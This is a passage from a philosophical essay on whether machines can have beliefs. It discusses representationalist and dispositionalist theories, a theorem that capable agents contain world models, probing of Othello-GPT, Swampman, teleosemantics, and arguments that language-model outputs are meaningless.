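Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that psychologists have discovered facts about belief that dispositions can't explain. In an old card-sorting experiment, people who had to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that the second group's belief about the task contains negations, so people in that group have to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not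 a heart" before they can act. A dispositionalist who says that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly is only redescribing the result.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they meet evidence against something they believe. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had volunteers do the pointless task of turning knobs, then asked them to tell the next volunteers that it was fun. Some were paid $20 and others $1. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who had lied for $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the task had been fun.

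Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat such regularities as laws of belief and use them to explain the case of Geraldine, who denies that her son smokes marijuana. On their account, she has stored two contradictory beliefs, that he smokes it and that he doesn't. Any mention of teenagers and drugs brings up both, causing discomfort that she relieves by being hard on her friend.

They also cite an experiment on unconscious inference. People read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. They responded faster to an 8 afterwards, but an 8 did not speed up responses to a 3. If they had merely associated the two numbers, the effect should have worked in both directions. The participants seem to have applied a rule to the form of the sentence. A thought can have a form only if it has parts, and it is hard to see what the parts of a disposition would be.

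These findings are good evidence that people have structured representations, but showing that beliefs *are* representations takes a further argument. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer one based on causation. A glass doesn't break from fragility alone, since something has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to go to the fridge produces no movement until some mental event triggers it. A dispositionalist might answer that whatever underlies the disposition causes the behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this is a brain state, the brain states that go with any one belief are too varied to explain behaviour reliably. If it is a psychological state, they argue, the only serious candidates are representations, so the dispositionalist has accepted representationalism.

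In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel compares this to insisting that every extravert must have an inner switch flipped to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain why she talks so much at parties. Something in her brain does explain it, but being an extravert consists in the pattern of behaviour and feeling. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already replied to a similar comparison. They argued that someone's conscientiousness helps us predict that he will wash his dishes, but isn't part of the mechanism that makes him do it. A belief does seem to be part of a mechanism, because people draw conclusions from it.

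That is plausible for a belief that someone is consciously reasoning with, and Schwitzgebel accepts that language-like representations sometimes play a role there. He doubts that most beliefs work this way. He adds that the experiments concern human beings. If the laws of dissonance were part of what belief is, an alien who gave up refuted opinions without discomfort would not have beliefs at all. Block called this fault chauvinism, and it is serious for anyone who wants to know whether machines have beliefs. Mandelbaum said in the 2019 exchange that he didn't much care to define belief. He wanted to know whether cognitive science contains something similar enough to belief to explain why everyday talk of it works so well. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether systems unlike us could have beliefs too.

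### A name that fades

The idea that a representation is either stored or not fits badly with the way people forget. At college, Schwitzgebel could easily recall the surname of his roommate's best friend, whom he calls Guericke. As the memory faded, he would still have been able to pick the name out of a list, but less and less reliably, until he had forgotten it completely. During the middle years he would have reacted in some ways like someone who believed that this was the man's name and in other ways not. There was no precise moment at which he lost the belief, but it seems that there must have been one if believing is having a stored representation.

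Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the case doesn't distinguish between failing to store a representation and failing to retrieve it. The name may have stayed in memory for years while becoming harder to retrieve. Access comes in degrees, since a representation may be available to more or fewer of the mind's systems, and with more or less effort. Moore and Botterill further argue that if a hint brings the name back, the name must still have been stored. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who remembers only that the name was German and began with G might pick Guericke from a list without having kept a representation of the name itself.

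Schwitzgebel's later answer uses the example of a student who learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a certain passage, then forgets this over several decades. Ludwig's lecture slides, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, summarise the answer in two parts. First, unless people never lose any representation, this one must disappear at some moment, and it is hard to say when. Second, if the former student sincerely says she has no idea, and usually can't recall the fact, it is implausible to insist that she still believes it because a trace remains.

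Representationalists can accept the first point, since a thing can vanish at a moment nobody can identify. The second point is more damaging because it means that a representation must be available for use, not just stored, to count as a belief. If availability comes in degrees, belief can fade by degrees on either theory.

Storage also seems unnecessary for belief. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on forever, and she can't have stored all of these beliefs. Representationalists have therefore distinguished *core* beliefs, which people store, from *tacit* beliefs, which they can quickly derive from the core ones.

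People can quickly work out many things they don't yet believe, so their ability to answer a question doesn't show that they had already stored the answer. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly see that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but few people believed it before doing the sum. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest finding out what someone has stored by timing her answers. A person who has stored only that there are eight planets should confirm this faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127. They admit that timing is a rough guide, since remembering an old password may take longer than making an easy inference. Schwitzgebel doubts that such tests could separate the time spent on inference from the time spent understanding the question.

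The example of 112 also raises a problem for grounding beliefs in abilities. A system could immediately reach countless conclusions if it considered the matter, but that doesn't mean it already believes them.

Schwitzgebel allows that people may turn out to have a representation of P whenever they believe that P, and objects only to defining belief that way. So if abilities such as planning guaranteed the right representations, he and those who define belief by representations could agree about which systems have beliefs and disagree only about why.

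### What an agent's choices disclose

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need inner representations. On his view, the world is its own best model, and an agent can keep reacting to what it senses. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a world model, in the sense that its choices contain the information needed to predict what its actions will do.

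The theorem uses the following definitions:

- **Environment.** There are finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes a given action in a given state, each possible next state follows with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can see which state it is in, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- **Goals.** A simple goal is to reach certain states, either at once or eventually, and it may also specify an action. Goals can form a sequence, and the *depth* *n* is the number of goals in it. They can also be alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault.
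- **Agent.** A *policy* is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.
- **World model.** This is a set of estimates of the probabilities *P*, with a limit on how wrong they can be.

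An observer can obtain the estimates by giving the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some probability that the observer doesn't know, and that the door shuts again after each press. The observer tells the agent to do one of two things. It can pull the left lever and then press the button ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. Or it can pull the right lever and press ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. If the door in fact opens with probability 0.7, the chances of success are:

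| *k* | Left lever (at most *k*) | Right lever (more than *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An agent with *δ* = 0.1 has to pull the better lever in every row. At *k* = 6, it needs at least 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, and the left lever gives it only 0.35. So the observer sees the agent switch from the right lever to the left between 6 and 7, and concludes that the door typically opens about seven times in ten. If the agent is perfect, the true probability must lie between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the range would be about 0.01 wide. An imperfect agent may pull the wrong lever when the two chances are nearly equal, which makes the estimate less exact.

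In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the expression under the root is 0.5 / (0.9(*n* − 1)). The limit is then about 0.75 at *n* = 2, 0.11 at *n* = 50 and 0.01 at *n* = 5,000. The first figure is useless, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The limit shrinks as the goals get longer, even for a poor agent. With *δ* = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, yet the limit is about 0.03 at *n* = 5,000.

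For a rare event with *P* = 0.001, however, the limit at *n* = 50 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about unlikely accidents. Every move with the two water jugs has a certain result, so *P* is always 0 or 1 and the limit is zero. An agent that met the conditions would therefore reveal the rules exactly.

Real agents may do well at most long tasks but fail completely at a few. Then *δ* is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals of every depth. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

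Their second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate results. Even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that don't limit how high or low each probability could be. Suppose it has to open a door with its next action, and it presses the red button rather than the blue one. This shows that the red button is at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. A thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature therefore needn't contain a world model in this sense, however well it works. The result for the planner depends on its ability to pursue goals in several steps.

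The first theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which few people or robots can. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It assumes that the environment can be reset, so that an observer can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. Under that assumption, any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its future observations. The resets needn't be exact, since starting again from roughly the same situation adds only a small error. But a person's life can't be reset, so the result doesn't apply directly to people.

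### Information and belief

A policy is a rule that pairs goals and histories with actions, and the first theorem holds however a system computes it, even if the system is a printed table of the right actions. The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information for an observer to work out the probabilities, whether the policy comes from a table or an agent that reasons, so it doesn't help anyone who agrees with Block that looking up answers isn't thinking. Similarly, someone could draw a rough map of a region from a list of taxi fares between every pair of towns, but the list has no beliefs about where the towns are. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its world model, for planning or anything else, or established what it knows about its environment.

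The theorem also leaves out error. It recovers the true probabilities only because the agent succeeds, but a believer can be wrong. A traveller with an out-of-date timetable keeps missing trains but still has beliefs about when they leave. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that covers such cases, in which the agent does nearly as well as possible *by the standards of its own model* of the world. The same method then recovers that model, true or false. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

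The result may help interpretationists more than it helps representationalists. Ines's choices between tickets for tea were ambiguous because the interpreter knew neither what she believed nor what she wanted. In the theorem, the observer sets the goals and only has to work out the probabilities. Likewise, if a system reliably does what people ask across many long tasks, its choices determine much of what an interpreter should say it believes about the results of its actions. The ambiguity remains for a system with goals nobody gave it.

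Representationalists need to know whether the system uses the information and in what form, so they have to look inside.

### Looking inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board. In work first published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated whether it represented the state of the board internally. They trained a *probe*, a simpler network that takes only the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white, and its predictions were usually right.

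As with Claude's rhymes, finding the information wasn't enough to show that the model used it, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity so that the probe would detect a slightly different board, for example one with a disc turned over. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is better evidence for a representationalist than the theorem provides, because it shows that the state affects what the model does in a way that fits the state's apparent content.

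Richens and colleagues warn that such interventions risk circular reasoning, because anyone who expects consistent changes in behaviour already assumes that the system has a model of causes. The warning applies to researchers who take the consistency for granted. In Othello-GPT the predictions might not have changed in the right way, so it is evidence that they did. A fairer criticism is that the probe recovered where the discs were at a given moment, whereas the theorem concerns what would happen next if the agent acted.

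Later work changed researchers' understanding of what the model represents. Li's group had needed a fairly complex probe, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler one was enough if they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that some of the main results have since been found to hold more generally. But they also take the discovery about colours as a warning that researchers tend to look for concepts they find natural, while the model may use others.

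The same problem arises with attempts to find out which statements a language model takes to be true. Researchers train a probe to classify sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" as true or false from the activity they cause in the model. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not", so it can't have detected truth in general. Later probes did better, but even a successful one may be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

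### Why inspection needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that even if researchers found a state that tracks the truth about many subjects, fits with other such states and guides what the model writes, this wouldn't show that the state is a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls *acceptance*, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A cautious cook treats every wild mushroom as poisonous when she is making dinner, though she believes that most are harmless and would take a small bet that one picked at random was harmless. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas what people accept depends on what is at stake. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes, and training a probe on a set of true and false sentences doesn't vary either.

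Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions, using rhyming couplets of the kind Claude composed. The philosopher Williams had observed that after a model settles on one rhyme, a rival rhyme can still influence how it writes the line. He took this as evidence that the model isn't committed to its plan in the way a person with an intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a good alternative open. Whether the rival rhyme shows a failure of commitment or a sensible backup plan depends on how the model behaves when its first plan goes wrong, so the inner state alone doesn't settle the question.

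They support the argument with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field around them. Scientists studied how the fish avoid jamming each other's fields by applying signals to the whole body at once. The scientists had not learned which other signals to try by opening up the fish. They learned this by watching the fish catch prey, which showed that signals from prey reach only a small part of the body, while whole-body signals mainly serve communication. When they applied the narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

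Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with what language models do across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text, and worry less about whether the models have mental states in the traditional sense. One can accept their examples and still think inspection is indispensable, because Block's look-up machine could pass for a believer in all those conversations. Researchers need inspection to tell whether there is a representation, and they also need behaviour to tell what it is for. For example, if inspection found a state that changed when researchers raised the stakes of a question but kept the evidence the same, that would be a reason to class the state as acceptance.

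Representationalism is less of a rival to dispositionalism than it first appears. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a stored representation is a belief, and not a desire or a hope, because of how people acquire, store and change it. Those are facts about what the representation tends to do. A representationalist who finds a state with the right content in a machine must therefore also find out how that state responds to new evidence, and what it leads the machine to do, before calling it a belief.

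## Whether a system's history matters

To call an inner state a belief, we must be able to say what it is about. Many philosophers think this depends partly on how the state came to exist. Block objected only to the look-up machine's present workings, since he thought a table produced by accident would be just as stupid. But if what a state is about depends on its past, two systems could have the same abilities and inner workings and still have different beliefs.

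### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

Davidson thought there was a difference all the same. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it from anyone who was talking about houses. Davidson therefore didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. As an objection to the thesis about present abilities, the argument runs:

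1. Swampman can now do whatever Davidson could do just before the lightning struck.
2. A creature's states are about something only if it has a suitable history of contact with the world.
3. Swampman has no history.
4. So none of his states is about anything.
5. Beliefs, desires and intentions are always about something.
6. So Swampman has none of them, and present abilities aren't enough for any intentional state.

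The first premise isn't quite right, because Davidson could recognise a friend and Swampman can't. But planning a route across a room, searching for a proof and designing a game don't seem to require a past in the same way, so the objector can restate the argument using only these abilities.

The second premise is more controversial. Davidson based it on the way words become connected with things. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to accept a certain sentence, that sentence probably means that the moon is there. A person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson held that all thought must ultimately depend on direct contacts of this kind. He compared beliefs to sunburn. Two patches of red skin may be exactly alike, but only the one that the sun caused is a sunburn. He allowed that an artificial creature could have thoughts, and on his view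 Swampman just needs time to acquire a history.

### Surroundings and the past

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment (1975) is the best-known argument that content depends on something outside the head. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. A woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth, neither of whom knows any chemistry, look at a glass and say, "Here's some water." Putnam argued that the first woman's word refers to H2O and the second's to XYZ. If so, they also seem to have different beliefs, although everything inside them is the same.

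The example doesn't show whether the difference comes from what surrounds the women now or from what they dealt with in the past, because these go together in both cases. They come apart in two others:

| Person | Liquid around them now | Liquid they learned the word from |
|---|---|---|
| Woman on Earth | H2O | H2O |
| Her duplicate on Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ |
| Woman secretly moved from Earth to Twin Earth | XYZ | H2O |
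| Swampman on Earth | H2O | none |

When the woman who has been moved asks for water on her first morning, it is natural to say that she wants H2O and will mistake XYZ for it. This suggests that the past matters more than present surroundings, though what she wants is less clear if she stays for forty years. Swampman has no past, so if he can think about the water he is drinking, surroundings can provide content without one.

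Twin Earth is only a minor problem for the thesis about present abilities. It shows that abilities don't determine every detail of what someone believes, but both women still have beliefs. Swampman is a more serious problem if Davidson is right that Swampman has no beliefs at all.

### Content from selection

*Teleosemantics* is the view that what a state is about depends on its function, meaning what natural selection, learning or training shaped it to do. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed two of the leading versions in the 1980s. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals survive and so explains why there are hearts today. Similarly, a certain state in a frog's brain makes the frog snap at a passing fly. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them food, so a teleosemanticist can say the state is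 about food.

Our distant ancestors had no beliefs about aeroplanes, so Millikan needs to explain how a state can have new content. She uses the example of a chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, even if it is a pattern no chameleon has seen before. Similarly, evolution may have given people a general ability to form beliefs, which then produces beliefs about new things.

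Dretske gave learning a larger role. On his account, a state carries information about whatever it reliably accompanies, as smoke accompanies fire, and learning can then give the state a function. Suppose a young jay eats an orange butterfly that makes it sick. Seeing such butterflies already produced a certain state in the jay's brain, and that state now makes the jay turn away from them. The state gained this influence because it indicated that kind of butterfly, so doing so has become its function.

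Teleosemantics is attractive mainly because it explains error. If the jay later turns away from a harmless butterfly with the same markings, it has made a mistake, because its internal state has failed to perform its function, just as a diseased heart may fail to pump. The mistake is harder to explain by present dispositions alone, since the jay is disposed to avoid both kinds of butterfly.

However, a history of selection may not determine exactly what counts as an error. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea in saying that the frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious objects, because only these explain why the habit of snapping lasted. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes a similar state in toads to represent something small, dark and moving. If the animal snaps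 at a small black pellet flicked past it, it has made a mistake on Shea's account but not on Neander's.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts that natural selection can occur without representations, but argues that it can give an organism's states content only if the organism already uses those states in an organised way. If that is right, a system's present organisation is necessary for its states to have content, even if its history determines what they are about.

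### Reasons to discount Swampman

Teleosemanticists generally have to agree with Davidson that Swampman has no thoughts when he first appears, which many people find incredible. Neander replies that biologists assign animals to species by descent, so a Swampcow, an exact duplicate of a cow created by a lightning strike, wouldn't be a cow. She thinks philosophers shouldn't change the biologists' definition because of their intuitions about an imaginary case.

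Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, asks what depends on the biologists' usage, and whether the dispute about Swampman is merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel kept to the far side of the trunk. Whether they went round the squirrel depends on which sense of "go round" is meant. Perhaps Swampman likewise thinks in one sense but not another.

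Millikan argues that present abilities aren't enough. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and the pressures of survival have kept them alike. Human beings form a kind for the same reason. Swampman is like Davidson, but not for that reason, so human psychology doesn't cover him. His brain also isn't supposed to do anything, so thinking is no more its function than making a good soup for cannibals. Millikan concludes that he can't think correctly or incorrectly, and therefore doesn't think.

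A system can fall outside the human kind and still have beliefs. Intelligent aliens wouldn't belong to the human kind either, and few people would deny them beliefs for that reason. Millikan can say that the aliens' own evolution gave their brains functions, but then her conclusion depends entirely on the claim that thinking requires a function, which her opponents doubt.

Millikan has a better argument against the idea that Swampman's dispositions connect his thoughts with particular things. His actual responses are a poor guide to whether he is thinking of Davidson's wife, because he may also mistake her sister for her in the garden. If we consider how he would respond in other circumstances, we have to decide which ones count, since he wouldn't recognise her in a good enough disguise and would greet a lookalike from Australia just as warmly. Millikan argues that limiting these to normal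 conditions requires a history, because nothing else can determine which conditions are normal for a particular thinker.

Another defence of teleosemantics compares content with water. People could identify water long before chemists discovered that it was H2O. Similarly, people can attribute beliefs without knowing about natural selection, and science might still discover that the content of beliefs depends on it. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that the comparison doesn't save the theory. Roughly, people had identified water as the stuff that fills lakes and quenches thirst, and chemists found out what that stuff is. People identify beliefs largely by the way beliefs explain and predict actions, and it is their present state that leads people to act, which in Swampman's case is the same as Davidson's.

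Suppose biologists discovered that the whole human race had come into existence by accident last Tuesday. People would be astonished, but they would still take one another to have beliefs, including beliefs about the discovery.

### A compromise

Perhaps a system's present organisation determines whether it has beliefs and desires at all, while its history and surroundings determine some of what they are about. Suppose Swampman is thirsty, sees a stream and steps over a branch to get to it. He plausibly wants to drink from that stream and believes that the branch is in his way, since he can see both. He may have no beliefs about Davidson's wife until he meets her. If he thinks of a proof or invents a game, what he is thinking seems to depend much more on how his thoughts relate to each other than on his past.

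Millikan's argument about dispositions is a good reason to doubt that Swampman can think about absent people or a rare metal he will never come across, but it is less convincing as a reason to doubt that he can think about the branch under his foot.

Some teleosemanticists have moved in this direction. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content but allows functions to come from processes other than evolution. As Williams explains, these include learning from feedback and contributing to the survival of a single organism. If finding water keeps Swampman alive, his tendency to look for it may soon have a function. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* also tries to reconcile the two sides. It still requires that the structures behind a thought get a function from whatever explains their "continued presence", but that explanation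 needn't go back very far.

But if a short history is enough, it is harder to see why any history is necessary. Suppose Swampman has no thoughts about water until he has existed for a week. On the first day he could already find water, ask for it and plan how to carry it home, and he need not be any better at these things by the seventh.

### Borrowed meaning

Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history, because developers trained it on text that people wrote. Critics say this history counts against it, because any meaning in its words is borrowed from those people. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call one version of this view *bibliotechnism* and trace it to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. Bibliotechnists hold that language models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people know but have no beliefs, desires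 or intentions.

The name "Shakespeare" in the 423rd copy of a biography refers to the poet because the author used it that way. If a page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident, the name on the new copy would still refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning. Words have *basic* meaning if they come directly from someone with beliefs, desires and intentions.

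Language models often write new sentences, which can't get their meaning in exactly this way. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism against this objection by starting with simpler programs. Suppose a program copies words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word has a derivative meaning, but the sentence is an accident, like letters formed by wind in sand. Another program takes a sentence from a book and replaces one name with another. It may print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

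Some argue that language models preserve *intelligibility*. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of English. Models produce intelligible text because developers train them on it, and they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Even new sentences can therefore inherit their meaning.

Newly coined names are a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there calls him Marion Starlight. A model can also draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts, which nobody could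 have named before.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of various people could explain what the new names refer to:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* Models without this kind of training can probably coin names just as well.
- *The developers.* One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if the names referred to something only in the first case.
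- *The user.* A program that generates random text could produce the same request by chance.
- *The reader.* Suppose a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before wet weather. People could learn something from it, but the frog's croak wouldn't have the meaning of the English word.

They think the last option is the most promising for bibliotechnists, though it needs more work. The problem doesn't arise if the model has intentions. On a standard theory, which they take from Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for something, and a model with intentions could do the same. So they count new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand these states.

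A bibliotechnist might reply that people often introduce names by description, as when a detective says, "Let's call the killer Jack." The training text contains many examples of this, and if models can inherit the structure of sentences, perhaps they can also inherit this way of introducing names. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald also mention the simpler option of denying that the new names refer to anything.

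Even if all of a model's words are borrowed, it may still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person can read French sentences aloud without knowing French, and whether those sentences mean anything when she says them is a separate question from whether she has a mind. People also borrow most of the names they use. A child can talk about Shakespeare only because a long chain of speakers connects her to him.

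### The argument that the words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models inherit even borrowed meaning. Their argument is:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have these intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

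To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement was false, even though it would be true on the interpretation most natural for her listeners. Her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she is talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that aren't ambiguous in English, because the same marks could belong to countless other possible languages. The intentions may be implicit. Sita needn't think about linguistic conventions when she speaks, but she must have a concept that corresponds to the word and explains why she uses it.

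They give several reasons for the second premise. The software that splits text into fragments often ignores the boundaries between meaningful units. It gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers identifies them as language. Finally, developers train the model to predict fragments, not to communicate.

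The point about "bat" applies only to the start of a model's processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a model begins with the same list of numbers for a word wherever it occurs, but each layer of the network then adjusts the list based on the preceding text. The state that leads a model to write "bat" in a story about caves can therefore differ from the one that leads it to write "bat" in a cricket report. So the code for the word isn't a reason to deny that the model intends to refer to an animal, though this doesn't prove that it does. The point about proteins isn't decisive either, since nerve impulses aren't marked as coming from the eye or the ear.

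Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call *ersatz meaning* to explain why chatbots are useful. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence, someone could read it by pretending that an English speaker had written it. People treat a chatbot's answers the same way, and can learn from them because the most helpful interpretation is often true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also challenge the claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose a community speaks English*, which has the same sentences as English, used equally often, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on its writings would end up with the same weights and produce the same text. They conclude that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. But a photocopier would also produce the same page in both communities, and they agree that photocopies usually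 have meaning. So insensitivity to the difference between English and English* isn't enough to make a text meaningless. They could reply that a photocopy preserves a particular author's words, whereas a language model composes new ones.

Their argument can't refute the thesis about present abilities, because its second premise assumes that models lack the intentions in question. Someone who thinks Claude intended to end its line with "rabbit" will reject that premise, or at least want a separate argument for it.

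### Training as selection

Teleosemanticists can look at a model's training to work out what its states are about, without first settling whether it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank answers that it trained the network on millions of old cases, repeatedly adjusting it to bring its scores closer to those of human assessors. With different training, the same network could have ended up predicting people's political affiliations or favourite films.

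Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas a training program changes each weight in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, since both processes favour some results over others and so create a standard of success. Evolution also selects among many organisms, while training usually revises a single network. But learning revises a single animal too, and Dretske and Shea both accept it as a source of functions.

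It is less clear what training selects *for*. Williams describes a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody retrains the model. If developers trained it only to predict text, "Warsaw" is still a success because it is the most likely next word. If they also trained it on people's ratings of its answers, "Warsaw" may now be a mistake. Raters prefer true and helpful answers, so the truth of earlier answers helps explain why the model answers as it does.

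This case raises a difficulty similar to the one with the frog. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, including false answers when the raters share a misconception. One could therefore say that the model's function is to tell the truth or to satisfy the raters, and its training history may not determine which is correct.

A model trained only to predict text might still represent the world, because knowing about Poland would help it predict what people write about Poland. Williams suggests testing this by changing a model's internal states to match either the real world or the statistics of language more closely, and seeing which change helps more. The two can differ. For example, people may mention Sydney with Australia more often than they mention Canberra, even though Canberra is the capital.

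Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They moved two models' internal states for cities away from those corresponding to the cities' true locations, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But Williams notes that they didn't make the comparison with word statistics. They also counted true answers as successes, although the models were trained only to predict text, so success should have meant giving the most likely answer.

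Developers routinely copy a model's weights from one computer to another. Teleosemantics can accommodate this, because organisms also inherit functions by copying. A new frog's brain has its functions because the frog's genes are copies of its ancestors' genes, and a copied model can likewise inherit functions from the original's training.

A random number generator could in principle produce exactly the same weights as the trained model, creating a counterpart to Swampman. For a model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance is about 1 in 10<sup>4,800,000,000</sup>, so this will never happen in practice. The random model would give the same answers as the trained one, but on a strict teleosemantic view its states would not be about anything. On the same view, if an engineer then copied the trained file over the random one, the model would acquire thoughts about Poland even though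 no bit had changed.

A teleosemanticist can accept this. Even a perfect forgery isn't a genuine banknote, because of where it came from, and perhaps beliefs depend on their origin too. On the compromise view, the random model might have no beliefs about Poland, since nothing would connect it with that country rather than an imaginary one. But if it chose the words of a line so that the line would end in "rabbit", it could still intend to write that word, even if the word didn't refer to rabbits.

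## Errors, limits and the rule a system follows

When Wittgenstein's pupil saw 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and wrote 41, he seemed to have grasped the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 55 as the next number. But all six numbers also fit a longer formula:

*n*² + *n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)(*n* − 6)

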